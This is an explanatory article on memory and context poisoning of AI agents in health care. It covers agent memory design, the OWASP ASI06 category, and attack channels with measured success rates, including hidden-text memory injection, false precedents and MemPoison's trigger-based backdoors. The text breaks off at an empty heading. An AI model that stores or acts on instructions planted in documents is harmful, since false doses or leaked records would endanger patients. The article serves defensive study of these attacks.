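# Memory and context poisoning in AI agents, and its effects on health decisions

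## How agents store information and use it again

Memory poisoning is an attack on an AI agent in which someone plants false or misleading information in the store that the agent reads during later tasks. An agent is a language model that works in steps, uses tools such as a database query or a calendar, and acts on the results. Many agents save notes, summaries, past cases and documents, and read them back when deciding what to do. In health care, these decisions concern doses, diagnoses and which patient's record the agent opens. The same harm can occur without an attacker, because a language model can write a false note by mistake and the agent can use it just as readily in a later task.

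Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* compares the attack to tampering with an employee's notebook. Someone secretly adds a note saying that one person's requests are already approved. Nothing happens that day, and the employee may finish several unrelated tasks normally. The trouble starts when that person makes a request and the employee checks the notebook.

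### Why an agent needs more than its context

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It produces each output from its parameters, which are numbers fixed in training, and its context, which is all the text the surrounding system gives it for that output. The context contains the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, the results of tool calls and anything else the system adds. Its maximum length is called the context window. The context is lost when the session (one task or one conversation) ends.

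*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on the same program all week. Without memory, it has to work out the program's layout again every Monday, and it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A health assistant without memory would have to ask for the medication list at every visit. Longer context windows help only up to a point, because the computation required by the model's attention mechanism grows with the square of the context length, and models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end. Developers therefore add memory, which is information that an agent system saves and can put back into the context in a later session.

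### What agents keep

The simplest thing for an agent to store is a fact about the user, such as "takes metformin twice a day", which the system can add to the start of every later conversation. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a set of tests for memory in personal health assistants, treats patient profiles, medication histories and safety constraints as the information that such assistants must maintain.

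To save space, a system might replace the transcript of a long talk about knee pain with a four-sentence summary. Each round of summarising loses details that came up rarely, an effect that Du calls summarisation drift. In Du's example, an agent handles 50 exchanges a day, and after a week the history of 350 exchanges has gone through at least three rounds. An instruction that a user gave once, on the first day, may survive the first round but tends to vanish by the third. A drug allergy that a patient mentioned once in January could be lost in the same way.

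Some agents store tasks that they have solved. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built one called *EHRAgent*. It is an EHR agent, meaning one that answers questions by querying electronic health records. A clinician asks a question in plain language, and the agent writes a short program, runs it on the hospital database and repairs it if it fails. One of the test databases has 26 tables and covers 46,000 patients, so much of the difficulty is finding the right table. When a program succeeds, EHRAgent saves it with its question, and later gives the model the saved cases most similar to a new question as worked examples. Each case contains a method for looking up information, so a bad case can misdirect a query about a patient who does not appear in it.

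Agents can also use a store of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up stored documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. A hospital might store its dosing guidelines this way. Document stores overlap with the other kinds because many agents use the same search system to retrieve their own logs, user corrections and half-finished plans.

Any of these stores can also serve several users or several agents. For example, one agent might take a patient's history, and another might read it when drafting a prescription. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assumed that all users share one memory bank when they tested EHRAgent and two other agents. A case saved from one user's question can then be used as an example for another's. They argue that this design is common because agents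 need many cases from varied users. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, exclude shared stores from their study because sharing gives the attacker a stronger position than they wish to assume. In a hospital, separate memories would largely confine a wrong entry to the account that produced it.

### One cycle of writing, storing, retrieving and acting

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a test of poisoning across five memory systems, write the cycle in two equations, one for writing after a session and one for retrieval before it:

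M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

The letter t numbers the sessions. M_t is the state of the memory after session t, and M_{t-1} is its state one session earlier. M_0, the memory before the first session, is usually empty. The full record of session t is τ_t (tau): the user's request, every agent action and tool result, and the final response. U, for update, is whatever the memory system does with that record, which may include extracting facts, merging entries or linking them. In the second equation, x_t is the user's request in session t, ρ (rho) is the retrieval procedure, and c_t is the text it retrieves. The system joins c_t to the request before the model starts reasoning.

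Suppose an assistant's memory contains the entry "lisinopril 10 mg", and in session 3 the patient says her doctor has halved her dose of this blood-pressure drug. The record of that conversation is τ_3. When the session ends, U replaces the old entry, so M_3 now contains "lisinopril 5 mg". A week later, she asks why she feels dizzy when she stands up (x_4). Retrieval searches M_3 and returns the dose (c_4). The model uses the dose and the question to advise her, and U uses the record of session 4 in the next update.

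If U had written 50 mg by mistake, the advice in session 4 would have been based on 50 mg. That advice is part of τ_4, so the wrong number could enter M_4 a second time, this time as something the assistant told the patient. Yang and colleagues leave retrieved text out of the record that goes to the memory system so that old entries aren't copied back into memory, but they keep the agent's answers and actions.

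In these equations, the agent writes to memory only when a session ends, so an entry from session 3 can affect session 4 at the earliest. Du instead models an update after each step, which fits agents that save notes in the middle of a task.

### Similarity search and top-k retrieval

A memory with thousands of entries does not fit in the context, so the procedure ρ has to choose. Most systems choose by similarity. An embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, converts every entry into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and texts with related meanings land near each other. The system converts the new request in the same way and looks for the nearest entries. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, accordingly describes relevance in such a store as geometric proximity. A common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the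 directions of two lists of numbers, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-k retrieval selects the k entries with the highest scores.

Shi and colleagues give the rule for EHRAgent as

E(q) = arg TopK_max sim(q, q_i), for q_i in L

where q is the new question, L is the long-term memory, q_i is the question attached to a stored case, and E(q) is the set of k cases that the model gets to see. Their similarity score works on spelling. It is the negative Levenshtein distance, and the distance counts how many single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one question into the other. Dong and colleagues ran the same agent with cosine similarity and k = 4.

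Neither score measures whether an entry is true. If two questions are identical except that one concerns patient 1023 and the other patient 1032, they differ by only two characters, so the spelling rule treats them as nearly identical even though the answers concern different people. A false entry will outrank a true one if its wording is closer to the question. The number of retrieved entries is also fixed, so with k = 4, three planted cases that resemble the question leave room for only one genuine example.

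Hospitals also keep facts in structured databases, from which a program can retrieve exactly the current medication list of a given patient. Du notes that these databases preserve relationships that a similarity index loses, but require designing the tables in advance.

### Corrupted entries, poisoned entries and a hard case

A corrupted entry is any false or misleading item in memory, and many arise without an attack. A poisoned entry is a corrupted entry that someone planted on purpose.

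Memory poisoning overlaps with prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. An injection confined to one session stops working when that session's context ends. Yang and colleagues describe an e-mail that misrepresents a user's wishes and tells the agent to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice. If the agent saves the injected instruction as a user preference, its memory is poisoned, and it may forward every later invoice too, long after the e-mail has left the context. Dash and colleagues note that an ordinary injection must be in the context each time, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

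Memory poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, which alters the model's parameters. Dong and colleagues point out that entries in a memory bank act only as examples in the context while the model is in use. An operator who finds a bad entry can delete it, but a model trained on bad data may need retraining.

Stored health information can be wrong or misleading even without an attacker. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (2026) lists differences between patients' reports and clinical records, late updates and mismatched data formats as sources of inconsistency that grow over time if nobody manages them. Some entries are true when stored but become outdated. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns users that a medication may remain listed after they stop taking it. Accurate entries can also mislead if the agent confuses whom they describe. People ask health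 assistants about their relatives, as *MedMemoryBench* notes, and an agent can later mistake a stored question about a grandmother's blood thinner for information about the grandchild.

A model can invent an allergy while summarising a conversation. For example, a patient mentions that her sister once came out in a rash on penicillin, and the model's summary at the end of the session contains the words "allergic to penicillin". The entry is corrupted because it is false, but it is not poisoned because nobody planted it. The software made the error without a hostile instruction in the input or a change to the parameters, so this is neither prompt injection nor training-data poisoning.

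Dash and colleagues describe an attack in which someone repeats a claim across several inputs, because summarising models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. If an attacker got the penicillin line into the summary this way, the entry would be poisoned, even though the model wrote it and it might match the honest error word for word. Telling the two apart requires provenance, the record of where a stored item came from, who or what wrote it, and when. Either entry could steer a prescriber away from a suitable antibiotic, but whoever repairs the system needs to know which it is, because an honest error calls for a look at the summariser and an attack calls for a search through everything else that came from the same source.

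The reverse mistake, leaving a real allergy out of the summary, fits the definition less easily because the sentences that remain may all be true. The summary still counts as corrupted once an agent treats it as complete in a later session, because the omission is then misleading. Du uses the example of a medical triage agent missing an allergy record to explain why clinical systems cannot compress their memory as freely as a recipe recommender can.

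Checking the chart would expose the invented allergy in many cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, ranks the authoritative record above what a patient recalls in conversation and describes mixing the two as a documented safety hazard. The design it rates most highly stores them separately and flags disagreements, whereas simpler systems let the latest statement overwrite the older one. A flag does not show which source is right, though, because the chart may be missing a reaction that the patient knows about.

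### Two success rates

Experiments on memory poisoning usually report two numbers. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned content gets into memory or the context. The attack success rate is the share of later queries in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In one test on an EHR agent, Dong and colleagues tried to make questions about one patient return another patient's data. They sent 15 attack queries, and 14 of them worked, an injection success rate of 93.3%. They then asked 30 new questions about the targeted patient, and 17 answers followed the planted reasoning, an attack success rate of 56.7%.

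Other studies use the same names for different quantities. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a defence against memory injection, splits attack success into three measures.

| Study | Poison in memory or context | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Injection success: share of attack queries for which the agent produces the planted reasoning | Attack success: share of later questions about the target whose answers contain that reasoning |
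| *MIND* | Injection success, as above; attack success at retrieval: share of retrievals that return poison | Attack success at the agent's step: how often retrieved poison influences the agent; attack success in the task: share of wrong final answers |
| Yang and colleagues | Insertion success: share of runs in which memory holds the planted text whole, reworded or in part | Attack success: effect in the session of the injection; behavioural reach: share of runs with an effect in at least one later session |
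| Dash and colleagues | Attack success: memory contains the planted instruction or a paraphrase | Outside their definition of a successful attack |

The "attack success rates" in these four studies can't be compared directly, because one measures whether the injection was stored and another measures whether the agent obeyed it immediately. The task measure in *MIND* is also flawed because it includes every wrong final answer, even those the agent would have got wrong with a clean memory. For a patient, the effect in later sessions matters most. Yang and colleagues found that this effect varied widely between memory systems, even when nearly every injection was stored.

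### Where health care uses such agents in 2026

Consumer assistants have the widest reach. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and in July 2026 it began letting adult users in the United States connect medical records and Apple Health data. ChatGPT can create memories from health conversations, but not directly from the connected records. The first version kept these memories in a separate space, and OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that they would never flow back into other chats. Early testers held more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space. The July version can use connected health information in any conversation, though by default it asks permission first. This can help someone with a food allergy find a restaurant, but it also means an outdated record can affect more conversations.

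According to OpenAI's help page for the earlier version, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, disconnecting a data source does not remove information already in chats or memories, which users have to delete separately. *PIA* (2026) describes another deployed assistant, which turns health conversations into structured records, lets users correct or delete them, and tracks the knowledge behind each stored annotation. Its published evaluation used only synthetic users.

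Stored information affects a dose most directly when an agent helps renew a prescription. In January 2026, Amazon launched an assistant for members of its One Medical clinics. It uses their records, laboratory results and current medications, books appointments and helps renew prescriptions. According to TechTarget's *Amazon One Medical unveils Health AI assistant for patients*, conversations with the assistant do not automatically enter the medical record, so neither do errors made in them. Errors can enter the record through visit notes drafted by software, which a clinician or another program may later rely on. In the best-documented failure of a deployed system, the medical chatbot Doctronic saved a false dose guideline.

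For record queries and long-term follow-up, the published evidence comes mostly from research systems. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, describes memories of past cases that guide the handling of similar imaging studies. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) describes an agent with separate rules for profile facts, reusable procedures and records of single episodes, but its 90-day trial used simulated patients, and an automated judge graded the results without human ratings. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a stricter system for patients who have left hospital. Its memory component compares each question with a structured patient profile and stops if the question mentions a drug that is missing from the prescription record. It would also stop if a patient asked about a newly prescribed drug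 that had not yet been added to that record.

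## What the OWASP category ASI06 covers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its Top 10 list of web application risks, and its GenAI Security Project now keeps similar lists for language models and for agents. Memory and Context Poisoning is the sixth entry in the agent list, under the code ASI06. ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the group that wrote the list.

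### From threat T1 to ASI06

The initiative's first guidance, published in February 2025, was a catalogue of threats to agents that listed memory poisoning as T1. The current version, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), defines T1 as exploiting an agent's short-term or long-term memory to introduce malicious or false data. It mostly leaves retrieval-augmented generation to OWASP's separate list for language models, because poisoned document stores were a problem before agents existed.

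A public draft of the agent list followed in autumn 2025, when the wording was still changing. OWASP released the finished list on 9 December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explained in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that OWASP issued a small update to the threat catalogue on the same day to align the two. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, still showed an overview in *Agentic Security* that was marked "Release Candidate" and called the category Memory & Context Injection, although his detailed slide used the final name.

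OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 in December 2025, and despite the year in the title, there is no later edition. In late November 2026, OWASP's page for the list still offered that edition, next to newer guides on data security.

### The patterns in the category

The release candidate and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, which uses the final name, give the same one-line definition of ASI06. Adversaries tamper with document stores, memory or the context window so that the agent works from false information, reasons with a bias or shows "hidden or risky" behaviour. The effects can reach later sessions and other agents. ASI06 is wider than T1 because it includes document stores, which the threat catalogue had largely left out.

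*Memory and context poisoning*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, uses the word "context" broadly to include conversation summaries, long-term memory entries, retrieved documents, messages from other agents and the agent's internal notes. Much of this is stored material that may never reach the model again.

Five patterns recur in OWASP's material and in summaries of the entry.

An attacker can poison an agent's document store by getting a false document into the collection it searches, without needing access to any patient's record. For example, if someone replaces a hospital's dosing guideline for a blood thinner with an altered copy, the agent may retrieve the wrong dose for every patient who takes the drug.

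ASI06 covers the poisoning of shared context, in which false information from one user or agent reaches others that read the same store. In OWASP's example, an attacker plants an incorrect refund policy in the shared memory of a customer-service system, and other agents then apply it. In a clinic's system, an attacker might plant a false note that patients no longer need a kidney test before starting metformin.

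Sharing can also do harm by accident. *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, by the developer Velida, describes Biotrackr, an agent that answers questions about his own health data. It temporarily stores recent tool results and labels each with its data type and date, but not the session it came from. This is harmless with one user, but in a system with many, a patient asking about Tuesday's activity could receive someone else's data.

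An attacker can manipulate the context window, which is the information the model has in view during a task. OWASP describes an attacker who spreads an attempt to gain administrator rights over several sessions, so that the agent never sees enough of it at once to recognise it. A caller could collect another patient's details in the same way, by asking one harmless-looking question per session. An attacker can also place a false statement early in a long conversation, where it influences later answers and may end up in the saved summary.

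**Slow drift.** PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's glossary entry, describes how repeated small corruptions shift an agent's stored knowledge over time. In OWASP's travel-booking example, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until the agent books chartered flights as free. In a health assistant, someone might raise a patient's stored blood-pressure target from 130 to 135, and some weeks later to 140. Each edit looks like an ordinary update, but the assistant eventually stops flagging readings that it would have flagged in the first week.

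Cooperating agents copy false entries from one another. For example, a hospital's intake agent saves an invented penicillin allergy, the prescribing agent copies it into its own memory, and a third agent writes it into the discharge letter. Deleting the intake agent's entry leaves the other two copies in place.

In slides for a security conference, OWASP (2026) members divide the subject slightly differently and add the trigger-based backdoor, an entry that has no effect until a certain cue appears. For example, a planted note might matter only when a patient mentions warfarin. Such a backdoor fits the "hidden" behaviour in the one-line definition.

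It is less clear whether ASI06 covers errors that involve no attacker. The public draft included unintended drift, such as content that a model invents while summarising, but the one-line definition mentions only adversaries. Under that definition, a false allergy counts only if an attacker planted it, not if the summariser made it up. However, the entry also recommends that developers stop agents from automatically saving their own output as trusted memory, which guards against accidental errors as much as attacks. The wider reading is more useful for a clinical system because the patient faces the same risk either way.

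### Boundaries with neighbouring categories

ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attacks that change what the agent is trying to do. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an e-mail whose hidden text makes the assistant send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider instead of summarising the thread as the user asked. This attack does not involve memory. An agent with a false blood type in its notes still pursues the right goal, but relies on a wrong fact. ASI01 and ASI06 overlap when the planted entry is itself an instruction, such as a saved "preference" to send every laboratory result to a certain address.

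Persistence sets ASI06 apart. The entry's co-lead illustrates this in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* with MemoryTrap, a coding-assistant attack that he and colleagues at Cisco discovered. The attacker's text stayed in places that the assistant continued to trust in later sessions.

Weaknesses in the channel between agents belong to ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. When agents exchange plans and results without encryption or proof of who sent them, an attacker can alter a message, replay an old one or register a fake agent. Encryption and signatures don't stop a legitimate agent from passing on a false entry from its own memory, because that message is genuine and arrives intact. Snyk's definition of context includes messages from other agents, which makes the boundary between ASI06 and ASI07 less clear.

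ASI08, Cascading Failures, covers a single fault, malicious or not, that passes through linked agents and gets worse as each one acts on it. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes normal network traffic for an attack, and the defence agents that rely on it shut down working systems. The poisoned entry would start such a chain, and ASI08 would cover the rest. In practice ASI06 and ASI08 are hard to separate. In his slides, Sotiropoulos uses almost identical words to explain how each arises, and only the examples differ.

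A related category, ASI09 (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation), covers users who rely too much on what an agent tells them. Sotiropoulos describes a case in which a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant calls the payment safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The case belongs to both ASI06 and ASI09, because the memory was poisoned and the employee trusted the assistant's assessment.

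Three entries in OWASP's list for language models are also related to ASI06. The prompt injection entry covers the method attackers often use to get poisoned content written to memory. The data and model poisoning entry covers tampering with data used for training, fine-tuning or embeddings. The threat catalogue contrasts this static data with memory that an attacker can change while the agent is running. The vector and embedding weaknesses entry covers attacks on similarity search, so a poisoned document store falls under both that entry and ASI06.

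References to these entries should include the year because the numbering has changed. In the 2025 list, data and model poisoning was LLM04 and vector and embedding weaknesses was LLM08. OWASP published a new edition on 3 August 2026, in which these entries rank fifth and ninth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Prompt injection is still first. If a hospital had logged an incident as "LLM08" without a year, readers using the new list would take it to mean hidden context exposure.

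### Classifying a false dose

Suppose a patient takes 5 mg of lisinopril, but her health assistant's notes list 50 mg. Which categories apply depends on how the wrong dose got into the notes and what happened next.

| What happened | Categories |
|---|---|
| A letter that she uploaded contained hidden text telling the assistant to save 50 mg | Prompt injection, then ASI06 |
| Someone altered the hospital's dosing guideline, and the assistant copied the dose from it | ASI06; vector and embedding weaknesses |
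| Someone changed a message from the intake agent to the agent that keeps her notes | ASI07, then ASI06 once the dose is saved |
| The planted note also tells the agent to renew the prescription without asking a doctor | ASI06 and ASI01 |
| A renewal agent, an ordering agent and a reminder agent all act on the planted note | ASI06 and ASI08 |
| A doctor approves the planted dose because the assistant says that it has checked it | ASI06 and ASI09 |
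| The model wrote 50 mg by mistake while summarising a conversation | Misinformation, in the language-model list; ASI06 only on the wider reading |

Several rows can apply to one patient. An uploaded letter could put a false dose into memory on Monday, three agents could act on it by Wednesday, and a doctor could sign the renewal on Thursday. Recording this only as ASI06 would hide the approval step, where the doctor could have stopped it. If it were recorded only as ASI09, the false entry would stay in memory for the next renewal.

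OWASP's threat catalogue includes a health scenario in which an attacker implants a false treatment guideline in a medical AI's responses, and later answers build on it until the recommendations become dangerous. This is close to what happened with the medical chatbot Doctronic. The catalogue files the scenario under T5, Cascading Hallucination Attacks, rather than memory poisoning. T5 covers false but plausible output that an agent reinforces through its memory, its tools or other agents, so an incident like this could reasonably go under either heading.

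### What the entry recommends

Velida counts nine guidelines for prevention and mitigation in the entry. Six of them ask developers to:

- encrypt stored and transmitted data, and give each component only the access that it needs;
- scan new memory entries and model outputs for malicious or sensitive content before saving them, using both fixed rules and AI;
- keep users' sessions and different subject areas apart;
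- accept only authenticated and curated sources, limit access to what the task requires, and keep sensitive data for less time;
- record where each entry came from, and look for suspicious changes or unusually frequent ones;
- stop the agent from automatically feeding its own output back into trusted memory, which the entry calls "bootstrap poisoning".

The last of these is easy to break without noticing. Biotrackr does not save raw tool results, but it saves the assistant's replies, which return to the context when a user reopens an old conversation. Velida gives the example of an earlier answer that told the user to always fast.

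PointGuard AI's summary of defences adds that unverified entries should lose influence as they age, and that a person should review memories before the agent uses them for a high-risk purpose. For T1, the threat catalogue also recommends cleaning up memory regularly and keeping snapshots so that an operator can investigate a problem and restore an earlier state.

### The list as evidence

ASI06 reflects broad agreement among specialists that memory poisoning deserves attention. More than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers contributed to the list, according to an OWASP press release (2025). A review board that included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated it. This process was serious enough to make the list a reasonable basis for a hospital's questions to a supplier.

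Some of the companies that took part also sell protection against the risks on the list. Palo Alto Networks says it collaborated with OWASP, and its guide describes how its own product helps with each category. These companies see attacks that academic researchers don't, but they also gain when customers take a category seriously.

Real incidents also informed the list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks "are not theoretical" and cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini assistant as an example of ASI06. Sotiropoulos reports that text an attacker had written entered Gemini's long-term memory and was still producing wrong answers weeks later. This shows that the attack can work on a widely used product, but not how often it happens. Estimating that would require the number of incidents and the number of agents exposed to them, and neither the launch post nor the press release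 contains either number.

So a hospital can't conclude from the list that memory poisoning is more common than, say, unsafe code execution (ASI05), or that attackers cause more false entries than careless summaries do. Overlapping categories would also make incidents harder to count, because two hospitals could file the same false dose under different codes. Experiments can measure how often an attempted attack succeeds, but a hospital would still need to know how many people try.

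## How false content gets into memory

An agent fills its memory from whatever it reads while working, so an attacker rarely has to break into that memory. Dash and colleagues sort these memory writes into four channels, according to what triggers the write and what determines its wording. In the first, the agent follows an instruction in a piece of text and stores exactly the content specified. In the other three, the model selects what to store.

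| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the stored text | Attack classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction itself | Explicit command insertion; conditional command insertion |
| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a general rule about what to save | The model's judgement | Policy-conformant fact injection; false precedent insertion |
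| Automatic summary | A full context or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | Salience-driven compaction poisoning |
| Experience to procedure | A task that the agent has just completed | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | Skill-procedure insertion |

The attacker in the study is an outsider who can only place text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, in a document or email, or in a tool's output. The attacker cannot see the agent's memory, change the developer's instructions or write messages as the user.

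Nine structural weaknesses make the channels exploitable. Two are in language models, two are in the instructions that developers write, and five are in the system's design. Two of the design weaknesses affect every channel except the last. First, the user's messages, web pages, tool results and old memories all share one context, so text from any of them can influence what the agent saves. Second, after the model decides to save an entry, usually nothing checks it before it is stored.

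### Text that tells the agent to remember something

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. If a leaflet contains an instruction to remember something, the model may treat it as a request from the user. Explicit command insertion relies on this weakness, the first of the two model weaknesses. For example, a patient might upload a PDF about knee exercises that contains, near the end, an instruction for the assistant to remember that she prefers a certain brand of painkiller. To attempt this, the attacker only has to write the PDF and get it to her.

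In conditional command insertion, the planted text tells the agent to save something once the patient says yes, and the surrounding material leads the agent to ask a question to which most people would say yes. The patient then seems to have approved the entry herself.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) followed planted memory entries from storage through retrieval to their effect on a later conversation. They built reusable attack text that can carry any false memory inside any document. They used one language model to write candidate versions and criticise the failures, and a different model as the practice target. They then tested 30 promising candidates on two Claude models and kept one.

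The researchers placed this text in 700 documents from 15 sources, including court cases, patents, news articles and e-mails. In 500 of the documents, the text contained a false belief, preference or personal detail about the user. Some of the personal details were invented health conditions, such as type 2 diabetes. In the other 200, it contained a false standing instruction that would change how an agent uses its tools.

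The tests covered two designs. In one, the assistant itself uses a tool to write to memory. In the other, a separate program called a memory manager reads the user's question and the assistant's reply, and extracts what to save. The manager never receives the document containing the false content, so a false entry reaches memory only if the document first influences the reply.

| Model | Stored by the assistant: belief / instruction | Stored by the manager: belief / instruction | Used once retrieved: belief / instruction |
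|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 80.4% / 61.5% | 42% / 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 75.0% / 46.5% | 54% / 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 13.6% / 5.5% | 69% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | 54.2% / 59.0% | 83% / 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 78.8% / 65.0% | 78% / 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 86.4% / 82.5% | 85% / 80% |

The last column applies to later requests on a related subject, for which retrieval found the planted entry 90% to 98% of the time. For unrelated requests, it found the entry only 3% to 18% of the time, and the models seldom acted on it even then. A false diabetes entry would therefore tend to be retrieved when the user asks about breakfast but not when they ask about train times. An attacker can raise the retrieval rate by rewording the entry so that its embedding is closer to those of likely questions.

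High storage rates alone overstate the risk, because stored content must also be retrieved and used to have an effect. For false beliefs on GPT-5.5, multiplying the rates of storage by the assistant (99.8%), retrieval (92%) and use (54%) gives about 50%. The study's own rates for all three stages together, on related requests, range across models from 41.0% to 73.9% for beliefs and from 3.0% to 66.0% for instructions. On unrelated requests, they never exceed 5%.

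Claude Sonnet 4.6 is at the low end of the instruction range. It stored only 6.5% of the false instructions, but followed 60% of them once they were in its context. It therefore filters out false content almost entirely before storage. It would probably do little to filter out an invented allergy that had already entered memory through a careless summary, because it would process the allergy only as an existing record.

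The software around a model also affects how much false content gets into memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed the same conversations through five managers, the share of false entries saved ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table's manager figures come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stricter manager would probably have produced lower ones.

Invented personal details were somewhat harder to plant than opinions about brands. GPT-5.4 stored 35.4% of the personal details and 42.7% of the commercial claims across all attack versions and defence settings in which the assistant wrote its own memory. The lower rate offers little protection to anyone relying on the assistant to keep a correct list of diagnoses.

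The team also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the results show that the method works on real products but can't be used to estimate how often it works.

### Statements that look worth keeping

Many agents have a standing instruction to save anything relevant or important. This is a weakness in the prompt because the instruction is vague, and the model has to guess what qualifies. The model guesses worse when a context mixes many sources, because it cannot reliably tell which source each statement came from.

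Policy-conformant fact injection exploits both. The attacker presents a false statement as ordinary information. For example, a web page might state that a certain online pharmacy handles urgent refills for a clinic's patients. The agent saves this because it looks useful, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands misses it because it contains no command.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports an example that the security company Forcepoint described in August 2026. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains a paragraph invisible to human visitors. The paragraph names a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The program that extracts the page's text treats hidden and visible words alike, so the assistant stores the claim as a fact and repeats it a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

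Tool outputs can carry false statements into an agent's context. If an agent looks up a drug in a database with a free-text comment field, the comment enters the context along with the official dose. An attacker needs only permission to edit the comment, which may be much easier to get than control of the database or the agent.

In false precedent insertion, the planted text imitates the agent's own records of past work. It names a task, lists the steps and reports success. For example, a file might describe an earlier check of a patient's medicines in which the agent got the standard doses from an outside website. An agent that stores this as its own experience may use the same website next time.

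### How MemPoison gets past selective memory

Some memory systems don't store conversations as they are. They extract selected facts, discard what seems unimportant and reword the rest. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *MemPoison*, published an attack on such systems in May 2026. (A different paper, from July 2026, has the same name.)

One attack plants a backdoor that activates when a later question contains a certain trigger phrase. Earlier attacks such as AgentPoison place the trigger next to the false statement. Selective memory disrupts this because the extractor may drop the trigger as noise, save it separately from the statement or change its wording.

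Wang and colleagues dealt with these problems as follows:

- They write a sentence in which the trigger and the false statement depend on each other, so that the extractor treats them as a single fact.
- They make the trigger resemble the name of a person, place or organisation. A summary may rephrase a patient's symptoms, but it will usually keep the name of her clinic.
- They search by computer for trigger words that group the poisoned texts tightly in the embedding space. The search reduces the average squared distance of these texts from their common centre, and penalises any that come within a set distance of the clusters of ordinary entries. A question with the trigger then lands near the poisoned entry, and a question without it lands elsewhere.

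The attack was tested on a medical question-answering agent with 2,000 genuine entries in memory, to which a single exchange added one poisoned entry. When a later question contained the trigger, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 90% of cases with the memory system A-Mem, 77% with LangMem and 94% with Mem0. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within two percentage points of the clean agent's, so routine quality checks would not have detected the attack. AgentPoison and MINJA, the query-only attack by Dong and colleagues, succeeded in at most 11% of cases on the same three systems.

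In the comparison tests, the three systems stored a false medical statement in 99% to 100% of attempts when the researchers submitted it without any trigger. They stored it because their filters remove content that looks trivial but do not check whether content is true. The statement did not affect answers to the test questions because retrieval never ranked it first.

The attack has six parts, from writing the sentence to getting an answer, and the trigger is the hardest to arrange in practice.

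The attacker has to choose a trigger, write the sentence and get the agent to read it. The sentence must then survive extraction into memory, be retrieved later and change the agent's answer. Most of these steps don't need the victim's help, but the trigger must also appear in the later question. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger in another document that the victim will ask the agent to read.

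To get false content into memory, the attacker needs either a document that the victim's agent will open or access to a shared workspace whose agent remembers what anyone says. The paper's examples of shared memory in health care are Nuance DAX Copilot and Epic AI Charting, which summarise conversations between patients and clinicians into records that several staff members read. The paper did not test either product.

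The paper tested Hermes, an open-source agent that anyone can install, by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time with four of the seven language models, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, where separate software wrote the memories, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted entry 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also resisted saving false instructions far better than it resisted using them.

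### Automatic session summaries

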